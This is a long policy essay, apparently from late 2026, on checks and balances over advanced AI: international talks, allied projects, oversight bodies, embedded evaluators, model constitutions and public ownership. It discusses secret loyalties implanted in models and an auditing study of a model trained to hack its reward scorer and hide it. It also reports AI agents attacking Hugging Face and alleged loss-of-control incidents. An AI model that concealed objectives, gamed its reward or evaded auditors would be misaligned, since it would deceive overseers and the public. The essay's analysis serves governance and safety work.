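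Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which described a more general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

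| What a joint limit would need | What the two governments had announced by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous incidents | A channel, with no public threshold for using it |
| Shared tests for dangerous capabilities | An American expectation of exchanging methods |
| Limits on military use | Human involvement, by Bessent's account |
| Rules on who may train the most capable systems | "Joint guardrails" without published terms |
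| Inspection of data centres | Nothing |

Even the planned U.S.-China incident channel needs more work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government couldn't warn the other about accidents its companies had kept from it.

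The talks may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reports. America leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China therefore has reason to refuse a limit that would freeze present capabilities and preserve the American lead, while Washington would be hard to persuade to accept one that let China catch up first.

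One way to compensate China would be to ease controls on chip exports in return for safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such deal, and calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. The exchange would favor China over time, since it would keep the chips if it later dropped its promises. Washington has instead been tightening controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected to Washington's November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

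The agreements so far also rely heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". To survive a change of leader, an arrangement needs inspectors, published terms and some penalty for leaving.

If the two governments agreed on an effective limit, people elsewhere would have reason to worry, because two powers that controlled all the most capable AI could set terms for everyone else. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to make a similar inequality acceptable by offering other states help with civilian nuclear energy and a commitment to work towards disarmament. Belfield borrows part of that bargain. Under his plan, an international AI agency would monitor safeguards and spread the benefits, and states with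 certified regulation could import advanced chips. This gives most countries a reason to join, but China would have less reason because it makes its own chips.

### One allied project

Other proposals would merge the leading developers into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. Such a programme would put the most dangerous capability under one government and give its rivals a clear reason to sabotage it.

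Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues the partnership could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state. With no close competitor inside the alliance, it would be freer to delay a model, and it would have fewer buildings to guard against theft.

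America's allies would need more than a promise of influence before they closed their own AI projects to join an American-led one. Britain sent scientists to the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear information, and the British had to build their own bomb. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality. An ally would want part of the hardware on its territory, or a legal veto that a new president couldn't cancel.

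A single project would also remove the protection against coups that competition between developers now provides, and a secret loyalty in the project's model would spread to every ally at once. The merger might still be worth its risks if the alternative were a reckless race, but only if outsiders could inspect the project and several bodies had to approve what it did. Without those conditions, the allies would be creating the position that someone planning a coup would most want to hold.

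### Few custodians, many decision-makers

The second step of Herd's argument gives a reason to limit how many people have custody of a dangerous system, since each of them could cause a catastrophe alone. That reason doesn't apply to the people who decide what the custodians may do, because each additional person whose consent is required makes misuse harder.

Suppose five officials each have an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to misuse a dangerous system, and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a use that everyone needs.

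| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance that a needed use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a copy and can act alone | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| One official decides | 5% | 10% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 41% |

Giving each official a copy is the most dangerous choice, as Herd would expect. But requiring three of the five to agree is about forty times less likely to lead to misuse than trusting one, and also less likely to block something necessary. This holds only if the officials decide independently. If one president appointed all five and they always voted together, the chance of misuse would be 5 percent, the same as with one official.

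cousin_it's best historical example fits this distinction. He notes that India had repeated famines under British rule, which killed many millions, and that famines on that scale ended with independence. Independence gave Indians authority over their government. It did not give each of them an army. The example is good evidence for letting the people affected by power control it, and no evidence for handing out dangerous weapons.

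Keeping a dangerous capability in few hands doesn't by itself ensure that the decision to use it is shared. Few states have nuclear weapons, and control over their use varies. The United States keeps bombs in several European countries for those countries' aircraft to carry. American troops guard the bombs, so in practice the United States and the host country must both agree to use them. But the American president can order a launch of the United States' own missiles without anyone else's agreement.

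The public can still use AI that only a few organizations control. As one commenter on the debate points out, companies already sell access to frontier models while refusing the most dangerous requests. He suggests choosing those restrictions more democratically and making it much harder for a company, a group of hackers or a head of state to seize the system. Customers would still depend on whoever ran the service, without the independence that open weights give them. That loss is serious enough that such narrow control is justified only for systems that could do irreversible harm on a huge scale.

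Broad authority can be slow. A committee may take days to approve a response to a cyberattack that lasts an hour, so its members would have to agree in advance on what the custodians may do in an emergency and review their actions afterwards. Secrecy is another problem, because some dangers are hard to discuss openly without teaching people how to cause them, and decision-makers who know little will tend to approve whatever the custodians recommend. The custodians may also disobey. If they can run the machines alone, the authority a treaty gives to voters, courts and allied governments will do little to restrain them.

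## Dividing control among bodies that can check one another

A committee with authority over an AI system needs an independent body to check the system's custodians. But even a body that can see what the custodians do and block it may do nothing, because inspectors who object can lose friends, clients or their careers. A check therefore works only if the body responsible for it can see what the holder of power does, can stop it, is independent of the holder, and has a reason to act.

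Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, could read Enron's books and refuse to approve its accounts. But in 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so the firm had little independence and a strong reason to keep Enron happy. It went on approving misleading accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001.

James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, wrote in 1788 that officials in each branch of government should have personal motives to resist the other branches. Rival AI developers have such a motive, since each may win customers by exposing a flaw in a competitor's model. A company's own safety staff have less motive to resist a release if it would raise the value of their shares.

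Several bodies can meet the four conditions between them. For example, an evaluator may find a danger that only a court has the power to stop. Together they can restrain a company, as long as the evaluator is free to tell the court what it found.

### When one actor captures several checks

Suppose three bodies oversee a developer and each has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop an abuse. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that one actor has captured all three, so that none would stop the abuse, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7 percent.

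| Number of checks | Chance that one actor captures all of them | Chance that every check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.8% |

With these invented numbers, adding two more checks barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of capture nearly halves it. A long list of oversight bodies can therefore make people feel safer than they are.

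Oversight bodies can be captured without bribery. A president might appoint the regulator, the prosecutor and the auditors, or a company might choose and pay all its evaluators. Several bodies might also rely on the same AI system. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. If every oversight body used the same model for such work, a single flaw or secret loyalty in it could mislead them all.

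### Sharing the strongest systems

Several developers of similar strength can examine one another's systems, but a chief executive or president might still have AI that nobody outside their circle can use. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the best systems, with the choice of groups depending on how dangerous each capability is.

| Capability | Who should have access |
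|---|---|
| Strategy, forecasting and persuasion | The public where possible, or else company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors |
| Weapons design | Few people, under several government bodies |

If an opposition party had access to the same AI adviser as the president, the party could ask it how he might get around the constitution and prepare for those moves. Where a capability is too dangerous to share, Forethought wants several trusted outsiders to monitor how others use it. Denying everyone access is safe only if nobody can bypass the safeguards, since a person who could would be the only one with the capability.

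A company can run far more copies of a model than a parliamentary committee can, so giving both access to it doesn't make them equally powerful. Shared access helps outsiders see what the model can do and gives them some means of defence, and rivalry gives them a reason to act, but they still need a court, a regulator or a customer to block anything.

### Buying from more than one supplier

A government can also protect itself by buying military AI from several companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems doesn't reach the whole force. Forethought adds that the AI used to design and operate those systems should also come from different developers, or one developer could corrupt them all. Two suppliers that build on the same open-weight model would therefore offer less protection than two that don't. When the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of national security contracts, it gave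 up one of its few independent sources of AI.

Even with three equal suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would affect a third of the machines, which could be enough for a coup. Forethought therefore suggests limits on command as well. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could reach a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, an order to a large group could require approval from several officials, and a court could veto it if it were unlawful. Each weapon could have a remote off-switch that works even if the AI malfunctions. More speculatively, governments could ban autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising.

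These limits bring back people who can refuse an order. The limits would also slow the armed forces down, and an enemy who gained control of the off-switch could disarm them. Generals would therefore have honest reasons to want exemptions.

Forethought argues that some safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government can't change by itself. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic less than a year later weakens that example, because the Pentagon could blacklist the supplier for refusing to change its terms. Forethought argues more convincingly that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so a safeguard may prevent an attempt even if a determined leader could have dismantled it.

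### Looking for secret loyalties

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether auditors could find a model's concealed aim. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed.

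Four teams are a small sample, and a chief executive with an automated laboratory might hide a loyalty much better. The result still supports Forethought's view that auditors need access to the model's internals and its training data. Ideally they would also see the training code and the history of changes to it.

Developers can make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model by giving different teams control of different stages of training and having several people review all the code. Testers can try to insert one and see whether anybody notices. When training ends, engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and store it in several places. Checking the weights against that fingerprint later will show whether somebody has changed them, but it won't reveal a loyalty inserted before the fingerprint was computed.

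An audit can't stop anyone from using a model unless somebody acts on the result. A defence ministry could act on it by refusing to buy any model that independent auditors hadn't passed. This would help protect the ministry from the company, but not from its own minister.

### Openness about capabilities and instructions

Auditors can't examine a system they don't know exists. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the public hears of a new frontier capability three to nine months after a company first has it. It predicts that company leaders will keep secrets longer once AI automates their research, partly because they fear being shut down. A few dozen people would then judge whether the systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide what to do about their warnings. The essay compares this secrecy with that of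 the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

To prevent such secrecy, it proposes that companies publish their best internal scores once their models reach an agreed level. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the companies use internally, though the weights would stay private. The companies would also publish their reasons for thinking the systems safe, and employees could criticise those reasons in public without permission.

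Forethought also proposes that developers publish the instructions that describe how a model should behave. Customers could then check for clauses that favour the developer, and legislators could check for clauses that put the head of state above the law. Developers would have to withhold some military details from the public, but representatives of all major political parties could read the full version. Outsiders would also need evidence that the model follows its instructions, since a company could publish one document and train the model on another.

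One commenter on the essay objects that openness wouldn't distribute the power, because the government would probably take over the project. Even a sincere attempt to consult humanity would fail, the commenter argues, because no known procedure reliably combines so many people's preferences. This is a good reason to doubt that openness is enough. But legislators and courts don't need to know exactly what humanity wants in order to stop an obvious abuse, and they have a better chance if they learn of it early. Openness also carries a risk, because news of a large lead could give a rival state a reason to attack while it still can.

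### Employees who speak up

Employees often learn of a danger before any auditor does, but the company pays them, so they have little reason to speak up without protection.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, and quotes Balesni as saying former colleagues were afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff may become more cautious either way.

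California's SB 53 protects employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients. Adding them would help, provided that the law required evaluators to protect genuine trade secrets and didn't excuse employees who passed information to a competitor.

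### Rules against helping anyone seize power

A model could itself refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training. One of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests, as a soldier or official might, even if they come from Anthropic.

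The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions so that neither business customers nor users can override the company's most basic rules. It requires models to comply with applicable laws and commits OpenAI to preventing uses such as mass surveillance and the erosion of civic participation. It addresses seizures of power less directly than Anthropic's document does.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) relies on public law instead of a company's principles. Developers would design AI agents to refuse orders that break a core set of laws, no matter who gives the orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that obeys its owner but ignores the law an "AI henchman", and are especially worried about governments using such agents. The AI would have legal duties without becoming a legal person.

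The law has the advantage that legislatures write it in public and courts interpret it. But a plotter may be able to do a great deal legally. Forethought points out that even giving an AI a secret loyalty may not be illegal. A ruler can also change the law. In March 1933, after the authorities had arrested communist deputies or driven them into hiding, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. A law-following AI official would have had to decide whether that vote was valid. Anthropic's ban on illegitimate power covers such a case better, but it leaves a private company to define legitimacy for people in many countries.

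Somebody also has to decide how the rules apply in unclear cases. Forethought considers training models to follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, but those people could have intentions that nobody else knew about. If models deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to take power. Models that interpreted the text themselves might accept a loophole that everyone else found absurd. Forethought most firmly recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

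Even with clear rules, a plotter could divide the work into harmless-looking tasks so that no single request reveals the plan. To catch this, companies would have to keep records of use and have several people review them. Overly strict rules could hinder safety research, because researchers have to create models with hidden aims to test whether auditors can detect those aims.

Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and OpenAI its Model Spec without anyone else's consent. Either company can also train a separate model under different rules for a special customer or for internal use, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover all its specialised models. A developer could just as easily stop training its models to follow the law, unless a statute required it. Trained refusals are therefore most useful against customers who can't retrain the model, including heads of state. They offer much less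 protection against the leaders of the company that made the model, and almost none against anyone who can modify its weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The main new check of 2026 is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside researcher who works inside a developer and can examine its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Such tests also show little about whether staff respond properly to warnings.

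Anthropic was the first to give evaluators broad access. On 15 October it announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun working there with "employee-like access". Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations, but their terms are narrower.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Main limits |
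|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months looking for models that covertly resist control | OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
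| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that the company can require narrow redactions, and that METR can question them in public without revealing what they hide. These terms followed a dispute. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions,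 and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. This right lets readers know about a restriction, but they still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

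Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators may ask to interview more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That judgment seems fair for a first attempt that no law required OpenAI to make.

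AI companies choose their own evaluators, which limits the evaluators' independence. Some evaluators have their own funding. METR, for example, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. But Anthropic will directly pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in customers trusting Claude.

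METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI lets it apply what it learns about one company's failures to the other, within the limits of confidentiality, but it also means that a blind spot in METR's methods would affect both. The evaluators may also worry that they will lose access when a short pilot ends if they write a harsh report.

No one has announced that any of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. A public report could still help a body that does have power. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a report that contradicted a company's claims might give the state's attorney general a case.

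### The accord, the states and calls for a slower pace

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for four layers of control at each company. The first, as Mascellino describes it, monitors what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and includes controls to prevent unintended hacking. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

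This is a sensible chain of responsibility, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no test method. The companies will develop standards at their own meetings. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but that gives nobody a right to enforce it. The accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

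The accord may already have made it easier for OpenAI to defend a weaker promise than Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it didn't mention the pledge. Under the accord, the external auditor can have much less access than an employee.

Investigations by public authorities have legal force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents that an invited evaluator might never see. The Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into the industry, can also compel companies to provide information. But the state and the commission act mainly after harm has occurred.

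Illinois has gone further than the accord by requiring audits by law. California has set up a registry of AI auditors, which by itself only helps people find and compare them. Neither approach guarantees independence if the company still chooses and pays the auditor. A state could assign auditors from the registry at random and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no auditor has to please a particular client. Congress could still override state rules with a weaker federal law.

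Executives and staff have also asked for limits on the speed of AI development, though none of their statements binds a company to slow down. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and finally international cooperation. Altman agreed with the general aim, and employees called for limits in their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

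Evaluators inside several companies could make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, because each company could learn from them whether its rivals were complying. To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, but they would then have to trust each other's evaluators to be honest. Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. A government could approve a narrow safety agreement and attend the meetings, which would also make it harder for the companies to use them to divide up the market.

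### Buterin's forced diffusion

Vitalik Buterin looks beyond AI companies in his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025). He values what business, government and popular movements can each achieve, but fears any of them becoming dominant. He argues that distance and the difficulty of running huge organisations once limited how powerful anyone could become. Technology has weakened those limits, and companies can now sell products worldwide without letting customers understand or change them.

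His remedy is to spread knowledge and control, by law if necessary. He likes the European rule that made phone makers adopt a common charger, and bans on non-compete clauses, which let employees take their skills to a rival. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are. *Interoperability*, products' ability to work together, can spread control too, even if the company objects. For example, somebody could build an alternative app that shows a social network's posts without the company's ranking.

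Interoperability between AI models could let a hospital or a ministry move its records, instructions and automated tasks from one model to another in a day, so it could leave a supplier that abused its position. This would give customers more power to punish a company without giving anyone a new weapon.

Forcing companies to share the technology itself is riskier. A law requiring Anthropic to share its training methods would help competitors catch up, but it could also help someone build a model for designing viruses. Buterin relies on defensive technology to reduce that danger, though defences against viruses may come too late. A government could require interoperability for all models and exempt dangerous methods from forced sharing, but someone would have to decide which methods were dangerous.

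Diffusion makes collusion harder because more organisations would have to join. It also avoids much of the danger of deadlock, since a company doesn't need its rivals' permission to build a compatible product. Its worst weakness is that standards can take years to establish. The European Commission first brokered a voluntary agreement on phone chargers in 2009, and the mandatory rule took effect at the end of 2024. If an AI developer's lead could become decisive within months, standards would have to exist before anyone had such a lead.

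### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a balance among four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It argues that systems which screen job applicants, approve loans and select the information people see now influence society in ways that institutions do. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

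Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think lawmakers have wrongly treated AI as something familiar. Product laws apply when a system reaches the market and platform laws cover what users see, but neither addresses who gained power when engineers designed the system. The researchers would trace five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) between the four actors. They draw on federalism and the separation of powers to propose spreading authority among many centres.

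Tracking who holds authority could help a legislature notice shifts in power that a safety test would miss. If a ministry replaced its benefits officers with an accurate and safe AI system, authority would still move from thousands of officials to the few people who can change the system's instructions. The legislature could respond by giving claimants the right to appeal to a person and requiring several officials to approve any change to those instructions.

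Counting AI as a separate actor could also mislead people about how many checks they have. If a company trains a model to obey it, the company and the model are one centre of power, so a constitution can't rely on them to restrain each other. If the model doesn't obey anyone, it may be a separate actor, but then the danger is misalignment, which is a reason not to give it a constitutional role.

Separation of powers can help decide who may approve a dangerous capability, but it does little once somebody has published the model's weights. It also doesn't prevent collusion on its own, because officials and executives may exchange jobs, contracts and political support. *The Digital Gorilla* assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, where some courts, parties and newspapers are already strong enough to object.

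More checks can also cause deadlock, as in the earlier example where all five officials had to agree. Delays matter too, because AI agents can act much faster than courts. Anthropic waited six months for its clearest court victory over the Pentagon, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a weekend.

Legislators can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens while the checking bodies disagree. A risky training run could stop until the bodies approve it, and emergency powers could lapse after a few days unless the bodies renew them. The rule on training runs would be much easier to keep if it applied to every frontier developer.

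## Public ownership and public say

Regulators, courts and outside evaluators can restrain an AI company, but the public may still own none of it and have no say in its decisions. In 2026 politicians and executives proposed several ways to give people a more direct role, mostly through shares.

### Income, access and a vote

The public could get a share of the money that AI earns, access to AI systems, or a vote on how companies build and use them. People can have any one of these without the other two. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-revenue fund since 1982, but the dividend gives them no control over an oil company. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it freely, but gets no share of the developer's profits and no vote on its next release. Members of a citizens' panel could help write the rules for a model that some of them can't afford to use.

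### Half of every large AI company

The largest proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving a public fund half of each company. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* gives the proposed annual payout as 5 percent of the fund's value, or $350 billion, which is about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million US residents.

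The U.S. Senate text defines an AI business broadly enough to include makers of AI chips and advanced robots as well as model developers. A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

The companies would pay with newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, which would halve every existing owner's stake. The new shares would have to match the existing classes, including any with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who has 60 percent of the votes at Meta, would therefore have about 30 percent in its separated AI business. The rule might give the fund half of any special class of shares that Anthropic's trust uses to elect directors, which would weaken one of the few existing checks on that company.

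With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything. It would also put representatives on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Reason (2026) objects that these directors could act against a company's financial interests and so destroy the wealth the fund is supposed to share. The directors would have some reason to protect the business because solvency is one of their five goals, but the bill doesn't rank those goals.

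The fund would also struggle to find cash for the payout. The bill does not require it to sell shares to pay it, and fast-growing AI companies have little to spare for dividends. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it began trading in November. Paying all its shareholders 5 percent of that each year would cost $100 billion, more than its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. The fund could sell shares instead, but each sale would reduce its votes.

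Congress would also have to approve the spending, which could make the payments unreliable, as they have been in Alaska. In 2016 the state's governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and its supreme court ruled the following year that the payment depended on the legislature and the governor. Alaskans received $3,284 each in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. People who had lost their jobs to AI would depend much more on such decisions than Alaskans do.

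### Who would cast the public's votes

A seven-member commission would manage Sanders's fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. But a party that held the presidency and both chambers would write all the lists, so it could also pick the opposition members least likely to resist it.

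Under the bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down the same protection for Federal Trade Commission members in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the National Constitution Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling probably extends to similar commissions that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations. Sanders's commission would vote shares instead of issuing regulations, so judges might treat it differently.

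If they didn't, a president, who already commands the armed forces, could dismiss commissioners until the rest obeyed him. He would then direct half the votes at every large American AI company. Sanders wants to take control away from a handful of billionaires, but in this worst case his plan would give much of it to the president.

The commission might also be less able to slow AI down than he hopes. An owner of half of every leading developer could in principle make them all pause together, so that none lost ground to the others. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and a joint pause might break that rule unless the bill added an exception for safety.

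Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

### Five percent, and no vote

OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. Sam Altman proposed a government-backed fund that would hold 5 percent of each major American AI company, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, which relies on Financial Times reporting. It isn't clear that any of the other companies would agree. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes OpenAI's own contribution as a donation of 1 to 5 percent.

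At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per US resident. The government could hand out these shares only once. If it kept them and paid out 5 percent of their value each year, each person would get about $6 annually. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI has since sought, the figures would be about $205 once or $10 a year. The reports don't mention the stake carrying any say in the company's decisions.

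President Trump has been interested but vague. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that when TIME asked him about taking stakes in the two companies, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

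| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's suggestion | The administration's talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 50% of each large AI company | Up to 5% of each major developer | Undecided |
| Votes | Full voting rights and board seats | None reported | Undecided; the government has no board seat at Intel |
| Who would manage it | Seven presidential appointees, from congressional lists | A government-backed fund | Undecided |
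| Status in late 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Reported talks; probably needs Congress | No announced deal |

The administration's investments in other industries suggest how it might proceed. By late October it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, totaling about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the paper that the portfolio had many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer". The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake in the chipmaker Intel. The stake's value rose to $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. That is still an excellent return, but if families relied on a dividend from such a fund, the fund would need to smooth out those swings.

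In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) support public shareholding because it could give people a say in how companies use AI. They also complain that the public had almost no part in the government's decision to take shares in Intel. The Commerce Department demanded those shares as it retired a grant that Intel had received under President Biden. An administration could demand shares from an AI company in the same way, in return for a contract or removal from a blacklist.

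### When the owner is also the regulator

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that public ownership creates a conflict of interest, because a government can't credibly be an AI company's shareholder, customer and regulator unless those roles are strictly separated. If Sanders's fund existed and a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, annual payouts would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Voters would notice the smaller payout but might never learn of a disaster that the rule had prevented.

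Companies may see this conflict as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. The LPE Project, a group of left-leaning legal scholars, worries that companies will co-opt the idea. It says that Altman met Sanders after the bill's announcement and agreed with public ownership in principle, though not at 50 percent. Soon afterwards, Altman and Trump indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary scheme.

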